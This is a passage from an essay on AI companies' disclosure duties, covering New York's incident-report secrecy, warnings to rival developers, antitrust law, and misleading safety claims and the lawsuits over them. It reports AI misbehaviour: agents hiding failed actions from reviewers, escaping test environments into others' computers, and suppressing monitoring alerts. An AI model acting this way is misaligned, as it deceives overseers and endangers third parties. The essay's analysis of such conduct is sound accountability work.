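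The report also cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 companies on what they made public. They averaged 47 percent on risks, 31 percent on measures to reduce those risks and 15 percent on how people were using their models. The scores show that companies publish little, but not that publishing more would be safe, a claim for which the report relies on its writers' strong belief. Differences between companies are better evidence for that claim. Anthropic and OpenAI committed much more firmly to publishing risk assessments than Google DeepMind did, although all three face the same attackers and compete for the same customers.

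The claim is weakest on sharing secrets with the government, because this carries little risk only if officials can protect what they receive. Australia's experience with its Medicare statistics portal is a reason to check that officials can do so before sending them a file on how to defeat a biological safeguard.

### New York's exemption for incident reports

New York gives the state the information but keeps it from the public. The reporting section of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate publishes as *§ 1422. Reporting*, exempts incident reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law, so a journalist who asks for one has no right to it. The exemption also covers copies that the responsible office passes to other agencies. It applies whether or not disclosure would do harm, and it has no end date. It seems to cover even reports from members of the public, because they submit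 them under the same section.

The exemption also lists risk assessments of internal use, but it cites section 1421, while the duty to send the state a summary of them is in section 1422. A court would probably still read the exemption to cover the summaries, because the Act separately requires the office to limit access to reports on internal use.

From 1 January 2028, the office must write a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report goes to the governor and legislative leaders, but section 1422 does not require the office to publish it. The public might therefore learn of a February 2027 incident a year later and without the company's name, or not at all.

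There are reasons for confidentiality. A report that a company must file within 72 hours will contain guesses and may describe a flaw that nobody has yet repaired. O'Neill's worry that publication makes people less frank also applies. New York gives the same exemption to cyber incident reports under a separate law involving municipal corporations and public authorities. Bommasani and colleagues note that NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation safety incidents on behalf of the federal regulator.

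These comparisons are imperfect. A town that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim and is describing its own weak points, whereas an AI developer may be reporting something its model did to other people. Confidentiality also matters most where reporting is voluntary, because it persuades people to come forward. New York needs it less because it can fine a large developer that fails to report, though confidentiality may still make the report more candid.

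The four questions would allow New York to withhold parts of many reports temporarily, but not to keep every report secret permanently. The state's Freedom of Information Law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets whose disclosure would cause substantial competitive injury, records that could endanger somebody's life or safety, and records that would weaken computer security. The blanket exemption therefore matters mainly for reports that these exceptions don't cover. New York could instead publish a short notice of each incident, with the company's name, the date, the kind of harm and whether the danger had passed, and release the rest once the company had repaired the flaw. The chemical law is stricter, since a company can't keep a chemical's name out of a notice of an emergency release.

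The exemption does not stop a developer from publishing its own report, and a developer that accepts a duty of candid disclosure should do so when it is safe. If New York's legislators change their minds about the exemption, they may find it easier to open future reports than old ones, because a developer could argue from *Monsanto* that the state would have to pay for disclosing trade secrets filed under an explicit promise of confidentiality.

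## Telling rival developers about safety findings

New York's exemption keeps incident reports from rival developers as well as journalists. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw that a competitor's models may share, it must either warn the competitor directly or leave the competitor to find the flaw itself. Businesses do not normally have to help their competitors, and any duty to warn is owed to the people an accident would hurt, not to the competitor. Those people cannot fix the model, so a warning protects them only if it reaches the company that can. Similarly, if a bus company finds that its brakes fail in cold weather, it should tell the other company in town that uses the same brakes, for the passengers' sake.

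The finder did not create the danger in the competitor's work, which weakens this argument. The finder therefore has only the ordinary duty to help, which is weaker when helping is more burdensome. The duty becomes stricter if the competitor copied the faulty method from the finder's published research.

### A fault with a 30 percent chance of recurring

Suppose Firm A discovers that a common way of training agents teaches them to hide failed actions from human reviewers, and corrects its own training. Firm B trains its models in a similar way. A's staff estimate a 30 percent chance that B will repeat the fault and release the model without noticing, and a 5 percent chance that such a release would lead to an accident costing outsiders $20 billion. The expected harm to outsiders is 0.30 × 0.05 × $20 billion, or $300 million, and a warning that B acts on would remove it.

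The warning would shrink A's lead, since B would save the time A spent tracing the fault. Suppose A expects to lose $40 million in sales as a result. The warning would also make an accident at B less likely, which benefits A because an accident would frighten its customers and bring stricter regulation. If an accident would cost A $500 million, the warning saves A an expected 0.30 × 0.05 × $500 million, or $7.5 million. A can therefore expect to be $32.5 million better off if it says nothing.

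Even if B were certain to repeat the fault, warning it would save A only $25 million, less than the $40 million A would lose by doing so. But counting outsiders' losses too, A should warn B whenever the chance of repetition is above 4 percent, because the expected harm to outsiders then exceeds $40 million. The threshold should be lower still, because much of A's $40 million would go to B rather than be lost to society. These figures are invented, but A would have a similar incentive to stay silent under many others, because it would bear only a small part of the harm and would probably not have to compensate B's victims. It might also gain some of B's customers after the accident.

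$40 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, which is not much to give up for other people's safety. Losing that much could ruin a start-up. The start-up would have a better excuse for not contacting B, but it could still tell a regulator.

A has a weaker duty to hand over its repair. B's engineers can often devise their own once they know what to look for. If they can't, A should offer its repair at a reasonable price, so that it still has a reason to develop the next one.

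### Free riders, capability and the race

A developer that does no safety research could rely on its competitors' research, which is unfair to the companies that pay for it. But withholding a warning from that developer would punish the people its model might harm, who have done nothing wrong. A company that finds a flaw can share the warning and charge for the fix instead, or publicly criticize the developer for never contributing. A law requiring every developer to test its models would address the unfairness more directly.

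Some safety findings also make models more capable. For example, a method that keeps agents within the tasks staff have authorised would make those agents easier to sell. A developer can often describe the fault that its method fixes to a rival, supply a test that reveals it, and keep the method to itself. If the rival needs the method too, the companies can agree that it will be used only for safety, although the rival's engineers may still draw on what they learned in their other work.

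The objection that sharing speeds up a race is harder to answer. The legal website Lawfare quotes Anthropic on the risk of a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". A warning that saves B months of work would also help it catch up, and B might then build a more dangerous model sooner. In the example, the extra speed would have to raise the chance of a $20 billion accident by more than 1.5 percentage points to outweigh the benefit of the warning. A one-page notice about a fault probably wouldn't do that, but a full guide to training reliable agents might. A warning can also slow B down by giving its safety staff a reason to delay a release.

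### What competition law permits

A developer's lawyers may object that competitors are not supposed to cooperate. US antitrust law prohibits unreasonable restraints on trade. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that courts generally condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as direct limits on price or output. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", examining how the agreement harms competition and what justifies it.

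A's warning would be fairly safe under antitrust law. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that sharing information about model vulnerabilities, incidents and defensive techniques can resemble this. Discussions of release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are riskier. A can therefore tell B about the fault but should not say when its next model will come out.

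If A and B agreed to delay their models until both had corrected the fault, a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output and might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably stops courts from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition.

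Uncertainty about antitrust law discourages even lawful sharing. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, company lawyers don't feel able to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in late 2024, and a formal opinion from either often takes months. Its writers helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have some interest in stressing the problem. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. If he is right, antitrust law does little to justify A's silence.

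The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, requested an explicit safe harbour for AI safety work. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would protect companies that exchange information in good faith about six kinds of AI security risk. One is a model that substantially reduces its developer's ability to oversee it, so A's warning would probably qualify. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that safety was its purpose, and a company that received information would need internal controls against using it for any other purpose.

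The bill would also cover agreements to delay a model if the companies first notified the Justice Department in writing. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so two developers could postpone a model because of a specific danger and outsiders might never learn why. The bill also would not require anyone to share anything. It would reduce A's legal risk, but A would still be $32.5 million better off staying silent.

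Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that in the autumn AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was suspicious of the idea. Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, offered to meet with any developer that had a concrete concern. Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help.

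Guidance would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The complaint relies partly on a public essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which called for coordinated pacing. The lawsuit concerns a slowdown rather than the sharing of safety findings, but it may make cautious lawyers more nervous about both.

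### What developers already share

The main channel between competitors is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

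- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

Developer A's finding would probably fall under the first heading. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations. This restriction partly answers the worry about sharing findings that raise capability. But A could apparently withhold its finding without breaking the voluntary agreement.

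The Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had exchanged vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and safety protocols, and that the exchanges had helped them make their models safer. It did not say how many findings they had shared or give an example of a fault that a member fixed because of a warning, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share their most embarrassing discoveries.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a stronger motive to share information when they are harmed themselves. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation, the training of a new model on another model's answers. Copying costs each of them money, whereas most of the harm from an accident at a rival would fall on strangers.

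Anthropic and OpenAI went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse or could undermine oversight. They used simulated settings with some external safeguards switched off.

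According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, behaved most reliably. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and some gave detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, including o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4, resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models like GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. The two accounts of o4-mini are compatible, since a model can resist jailbreaks and still comply with a plain harmful request.

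The exercise showed that competitors can publish unflattering results about each other. But each company tested models that the public could already use, so neither learned much about faults the other had found in training. Each also chose its own tests, which makes the scores hard to compare.

In 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing information with developers outside its membership, which includes neither SpaceXAI nor any start-ups. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In November 2026, ten companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed a declaration promising to give early warnings and respond collectively to new threats. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had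 not signed and that nobody had explained how to enforce the promises.

### Lessons from aviation and software

Aviation has long had a system for sharing safety findings. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Airlines also pool flight data, so one airline can learn from another's close call before a fatal accident happens.

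AI developers could also protect honest reports and use a neutral body to collect them. A neutral body would reduce the antitrust risk too, because it could pass on one developer's warning without revealing that developer's release plans. Anonymity would be harder with only a handful of leading developers, since competitors could often guess who had sent a report. The Forum thinks near misses belong in voluntary channels, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. That is plausible, but voluntary channels also suit companies that would rather not tell regulators.

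In software, a private warning with a deadline usually involves one researcher and one manufacturer, but competitors sometimes have to work together. In 2017 researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors from several manufacturers, including the rivals Intel and AMD. The companies worked on repairs in private for about six months before the flaws became public in January 2018.

A developer that finds a fault could warn a rival privately and set a deadline, as security researchers do with software companies. This would give the rival time to act without letting it delay indefinitely. A software company can often fix a fault with a patch, but the rival may have to retrain its model and may not know whether it has the fault at all. The developer should therefore send its test for the fault along with the warning.

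Sharing findings only within a private group also leaves people out. Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team about the processor flaws before they became public, and some smaller cloud companies had to rush to catch up. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, makes a similar complaint about Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 large companies early access to a powerful Anthropic model to strengthen their defences. A warning about a fault in training should go to every developer that might repeat the fault, including small ones that cannot offer anything in return.

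When a type of aircraft has a dangerous defect, the aviation regulator can also order every operator in the country to fix it. If B ignores A's warning, A can tell a regulator, but no American agency has a comparable power to order every AI developer to check for the same fault.

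## Reassurance and silence that mislead

Suppose Firm B does receive A's warning, tests its own agents and finds that they hide failed actions too. For a year, B has told customers on its website that its agents report everything they do. The staff who wrote that sentence believed it, so nobody lied. But B now knows the sentence is false, and if it leaves the sentence up, it deceives its customers by staying silent.

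This is an easy case because the customers rely on B, B helped create their false impression, and B could correct it with little effort.

Suppose B's customers ignore the sentence on its website and record every action with their own software. B is then careless, but it deceives nobody, because nobody relies on the sentence. Most people can't check a developer's claims this way. They depend on the company even if they distrust it, much as a passenger who dislikes an airline still depends on its mechanics.

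If a journalist invented the claim and B never repeated it, B did not help create the false impression, so its silence is not deception under the traditional definition. B may still owe people a warning because its model endangers them. If one of B's salespeople shows the article to a customer, B can no longer say it had no part in the false impression.

Now suppose that B would lose its largest contract if it issued a correction. Without the correction, B still deceives its customers, and the prospect of losing the contract affects only how much to blame B. Even as an excuse, the harm from a correction should count mainly when it would fall on other people, for example if the correction would teach attackers how to exploit the fault. Keeping a contract that depends on the customer's mistake is a poor reason not to correct it.

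The list also needs a condition that B knows people still believe the claim, or is careless in not knowing. People at a large company forget much of what it has published, so the company should reread its safety claims whenever a test result contradicts one.

### How true words create false beliefs

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words mean. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is cooperating with them. Grice divided cooperation into maxims: say only what you believe and have evidence for, give as much information as the conversation needs, be relevant, and be clear. If a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners look for an extra meaning that would make it cooperative, which Grice called an implicature. In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round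 the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so he implies that it is open.

When a company is asked about biological weapons and answers that it tested its model thoroughly, it implies that the tests went well, since the answer would otherwise be unhelpful. It can cancel that implication by adding that some results worried its staff. Grice thought speakers can always cancel implications of this kind, which is why a company can usually correct a misleading safety claim in one sentence.

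A company that publishes a system card or a risk report is inviting people to read it as an honest account of the danger. The company could argue that the public reads all corporate statements as sceptically as car advertisements, which people don't expect to list the car's faults. That may be true of a product launch, but the argument is weaker for a document offered as an account of risk.

Grice's theory explains silence only where the audience expects someone to speak. Thomas Carson's work on business ethics helps to show when the audience should expect it. In "Deception and Withholding Information in Sales" (2001), he argues that salespeople have a duty to warn customers about hazards, to avoid lying and deception, to answer questions about the product as fully as their time and knowledge allow, and not to steer customers towards purchases they have reason to think will be harmful. He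 derives these duties from a version of the golden rule. A salesperson who would object to being sold a dangerous heater without a warning can't consistently approve of selling one that way.

Carson doesn't require salespeople to tell a customer that another shop is cheaper, or to warn about a danger the customer already knows. By this standard, a developer may keep quiet about a competitor's better model but not about its own model's tendency to hide failures. Carson is writing about customers, and most people whom a catastrophe would hurt have bought nothing. The golden rule still covers them, because an executive would want the warning if his own family were at risk.

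### Dismissal

Some of Meta's leaders have dismissed the danger. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called people who promoted doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) graded seven companies on 33 indicators, including "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement". Meta got a D overall and a D for information sharing, the group this indicator belongs to. The institute campaigns for binding regulation, but a panel of six outside experts assigned the grades.

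LeCun has said many times that he thinks language models understand too little of the physical world to pose a catastrophic risk, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. If he believes this, he has neither lied nor hidden anything. Other experts disagree with him, and the public benefits from hearing both sides.

Meta is easier to criticise than LeCun. Its safety framework, published in February 2025, described catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. LeCun was talking about machines taking over, but few people who heard a chief scientist dismiss the threat to humanity would have made that distinction. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. Meta was therefore reassuring people about dangers for which it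 had reported little testing. Zuckerberg changed his tone at the end of July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns".

### A softer message

Sam Altman's public statements have changed a good deal in eleven years.

| Date | Audience | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Readers of his blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
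| 16 May 2023 | A US Senate subcommittee | If the technology goes wrong, it can go "quite wrong"; the government should license powerful models |
| 30 May 2023 | The public | Signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| May 2025 | Another Senate committee | Requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" |
| June 2025 | Readers of his blog | The takeoff has started and is less strange than one might expect; the safety problems need solving |
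| September 2026 | The public | The attack on Hugging Face is the most serious unexpected behaviour OpenAI has seen |

Altman's June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", doesn't mention extinction. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI safeguards with seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safe enough for everyone to drive. The comparison implies accidents that society can survive and learn from, but in 2015 Altman was worried about an accident that society couldn't survive.

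OpenAI explained the change in March 2025. It said it had once expected a sudden jump to human-level AI, which would have called for extreme caution with early models, but now expected gradual steps and thought people could learn from each release. The argument is respectable, but it is mainly about how to manage the risk. Readers can't tell from it whether Altman still thinks extinction is a serious possibility, and someone who has changed his mind about a danger that large should say so and give the evidence.

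One exchange in the 2023 hearing meets all three conditions. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. The senator was relying on Altman, the sentence was Altman's own, and he could have corrected the misunderstanding in a few words. Gary Marcus, a scientist testifying beside him, then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Asked again, Altman said he feared the industry could do significant harm to the world. He may have just followed the senator's lead the first time, but without Marcus the misunderstanding would have gone uncorrected.

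### True of this model

OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and nothing suggests that this finding was false. The testers had worked with early versions, and OpenAI disclosed that the version it released was better at some of the relevant skills. Anyone who read the whole document could judge the finding fairly.

Most people heard only that experts had checked whether AI could escape and found that it couldn't, which sounds like a statement about AI in general. Three years later, OpenAI's agents were breaking out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI has since reported that newer models are much more dangerous, so it did not leave the old finding uncorrected. Developers can reduce this kind of misunderstanding from the start by naming the model and the date in every reassurance and saying that the next model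 may be different.

### A pledge withdrawn

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

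Anthropic announced the change, so it did not mislead anyone by keeping quiet. SB 53 allows changes like this, but a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

It is harder to say whether the old pledge misled people while it lasted. There is no public evidence that Anthropic made it insincerely. The 2023 policy mentioned loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024, Anthropic added in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Careful readers could have seen the change coming, but most people would have remembered the promise and never seen the footnote. A company that wants credit for a pledge should state the main exception beside it, especially if the exception covers something as likely as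 competition.

Employees may have joined Anthropic because of the pledge, and legislators may have thought a law less urgent because of it. Anthropic owed them notice before it departed from the pledge, while they could still object.

Other companies also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute found the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic still came first in the institute's July 2026 index, with a C+.

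### Panic, false alarms and uncertainty

Sociologists who study disasters have found that panic is rare, though companies and officials sometimes defend reassurance by saying that the truth would cause it. Lee Clarke's "Panic: Myth or Reality?" (2002) describes how people in fires and other emergencies, including the attack on the World Trade Center, mostly stayed orderly and helped one another.

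People can overreact without panicking. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. That advice covered a few thousand people, and about 144,000 left. But the plant's owner had played down the accident at first, and state officials complained publicly of conflicting information. People who can't trust the official account have good reason to be more cautious than it advises.

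Evidence about AI itself is limited. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic AI risk made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This weakens the claim that warnings distract the public from them, though reading a headline in a survey is very different from hearing that a dangerous model has escaped.

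The worry about false alarms is better founded. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) questioned coastal residents in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 missed areas that had been ordered to evacuate. The false alarms had little effect on whether people said they would leave next time. But Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that expected deaths from American tornadoes were 12 to 29 percent higher where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. Tornado warnings come often and leave only minutes to act, so people may tire of them faster than of hurricane warnings.

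If a developer warned of catastrophe before every release, people would probably stop listening. The developer can limit this effect by saying what would have to happen for the danger to become real and, if the danger doesn't appear, explaining why. OpenAI did some of this when it lifted its restrictions on GPT-2.

A company that is unsure about a danger may also prefer to say nothing until it knows more. That would be consistent if it also stopped reassuring people, since evidence too weak to support a warning is usually too weak to support a claim that the model is safe. Companies that cite uncertainty as a reason not to warn people, but keep advertising their safeguards, apply a stricter standard of proof to bad news. Admitting doubt also seems to do little damage to trust. In experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), one of them on the BBC News website, adding a numerical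 range to a figure lowered trust only slightly.

### SB 53's ban on misleading statements

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. "Misleading" covers true statements with false implications. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

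According to the California State Assembly, legislators added this exception during the bill's passage, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A statement must be reasonable as well as sincere to qualify, so the exception protects an honest expert who turns out to be wrong but not an executive who sincerely repeats a claim he should have checked. Saul draws a similar line with negligent falsehood.

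The ban would cover few of the statements described above, even if they had all come after it took effect in January 2026. LeCun was talking about AI in general, whereas the law concerns a developer's own models. A pledge withdrawn in public is not a false statement. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many lesser dangers. Silence breaks the ban only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. As with incident reports, the Act's fines apply only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for them.

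A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that a ban like this rewards silence. The good-faith exception should reassure a company that has evidence for what it says, and the risk summaries the Act requires limit how much a large developer can leave out. The objection is stronger for interviews and blog posts, which no law requires.

### The Federal Trade Commission

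Federal law has no equivalent ban, but the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A statement is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It also counts implied claims, so in effect the law recognises Grice's implicatures.

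Omissions are deceptive under this test mainly when they turn something else the company has said or done into a half-truth. In a 1984 case, International Harvester failed to warn farmers effectively that hot fuel could spurt from some of its tractors when they removed the fuel cap, and several people were badly burned. The FTC decided that a pure omission like this was not deceptive, but that it was still illegal because it unfairly exposed people to a serious hidden hazard. An AI company that never mentioned a danger might also be found to have acted unfairly.

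The FTC protects consumers, which limits its use here. A misleading claim about a chatbot's safety may well affect whether people subscribe, but one about an internal model that nobody can buy may affect no purchase, although the danger to the public could be much greater.

An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The inquiry covers allegations of unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which seek marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators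 could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. When it confirmed the inquiry, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

### Formal accusations

At least ten states have gone further and sued OpenAI. The suits are all civil, and the states have yet to prove their claims.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, and it wants to hold Altman personally liable (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that these suits mention cybersecurity incidents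 but mostly concern children and other vulnerable users. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, comes closest to catastrophic risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) argues that OpenAI warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring people that it monitored its own models and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, broke its own policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. A company that warns sincerely about AI in general can still mislead people about its own conduct.

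The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, although the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

California also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the state is right about the assurances, all three conditions apply. The public relied on OpenAI, OpenAI's statements created the impression of control, and attackers would have learned almost nothing from a published count. Readers would not have learned much from the count alone either, since losing control could mean anything from an agent opening the wrong website to one taking over a server. OpenAI could have sorted the incidents by severity and published the number in each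 group.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman says the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. He has a point, because California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and other companies may conclude that they should disclose less. But the deception claim depends on the gap between OpenAI's assurances and its practice. A company that had promised less about its safeguards would have given the state less to compare with its incident reports.

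## Exaggerating what AI can do

A company can also mislead people about danger by overstating how useful or powerful its models are. In the earlier example, outsiders approved a model because they expected it to save 300 lives and cause 100 deaths. Suppose the estimate of deaths was honest, but the 300 came from a press release and the company's own trial suggested the model would save 60. Outsiders would then have accepted 100 expected deaths to save 60 lives.

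Exaggerated claims about AI misdirect regulators. If an agency with four AI specialists wrongly believes that a model can do original biology, it may assign all four to the risk of biological weapons and miss the model's ability to attack a hospital's computers. A company that announces a breakthrough every few months also teaches people to discount what it says, and they may discount its warnings too, much as false tornado warnings seem to make real ones less effective.

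### Puffery, overclaiming and bullshit

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to take as a statement of fact. Overclaiming is stating as fact something that goes beyond the evidence. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay "On Bullshit" defines bullshit as what people say without caring whether it is true. Liars, by contrast, have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

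Suppose a medical model has answered 90 of 100 exam questions correctly and has never dealt with a patient. Three people at the company describe it:

- "It is a breathtaking leap for medicine." This is puffery, because nobody could say what would make it false.
- "It diagnoses patients as well as a doctor does." This is overclaiming, because the exam involved no patients. The speaker may sincerely believe it.
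- "It will halve cancer deaths within ten years." This is bullshit if the speaker has no forecast, never asked for one, and would have said "by a third" if that had sounded better. It could still come true.

Outsiders can usually establish overclaiming by comparing the claim with the evidence. Only the charge of bullshit depends on the speaker's state of mind, which outsiders rarely know.

Apparent puffery can also be a factual claim about safety. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that a model does what people intend. Only one of the six alignment tests in its results table includes another company's models, and OpenAI designed that test. The announcement's narrower claim, that Astra causes fewer misaligned outcomes than the other frontier models tested, is much closer to the evidence.

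### Critics who repeat the boast

Critics can also spread a company's exaggerations by taking its account of its own power at face value and then condemning it. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls this "criti-hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg supposedly sells to investors. Anyone who warns that Meta's advertising can control people's minds is helping Zuckerberg persuade those investors.

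According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complained in 2024 that researchers who criticize technology's harms often study hyped inventions that few people use yet and neglect what is hurting people now.

His argument shows that a company's boast is poor evidence for a critic to rely on, but it can't show that the boast is false. If a critic had warned in 2025, solely because AI companies said so, that agents would soon break into other organisations' computers without being told to, she would have been spreading criti-hype, but her warning would have proved correct by the summer of 2026. When a capability is real, critics who refuse to discuss it leave the public less prepared. Critics therefore have to find out whether it is real, which companies often make difficult.

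### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" there. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades.

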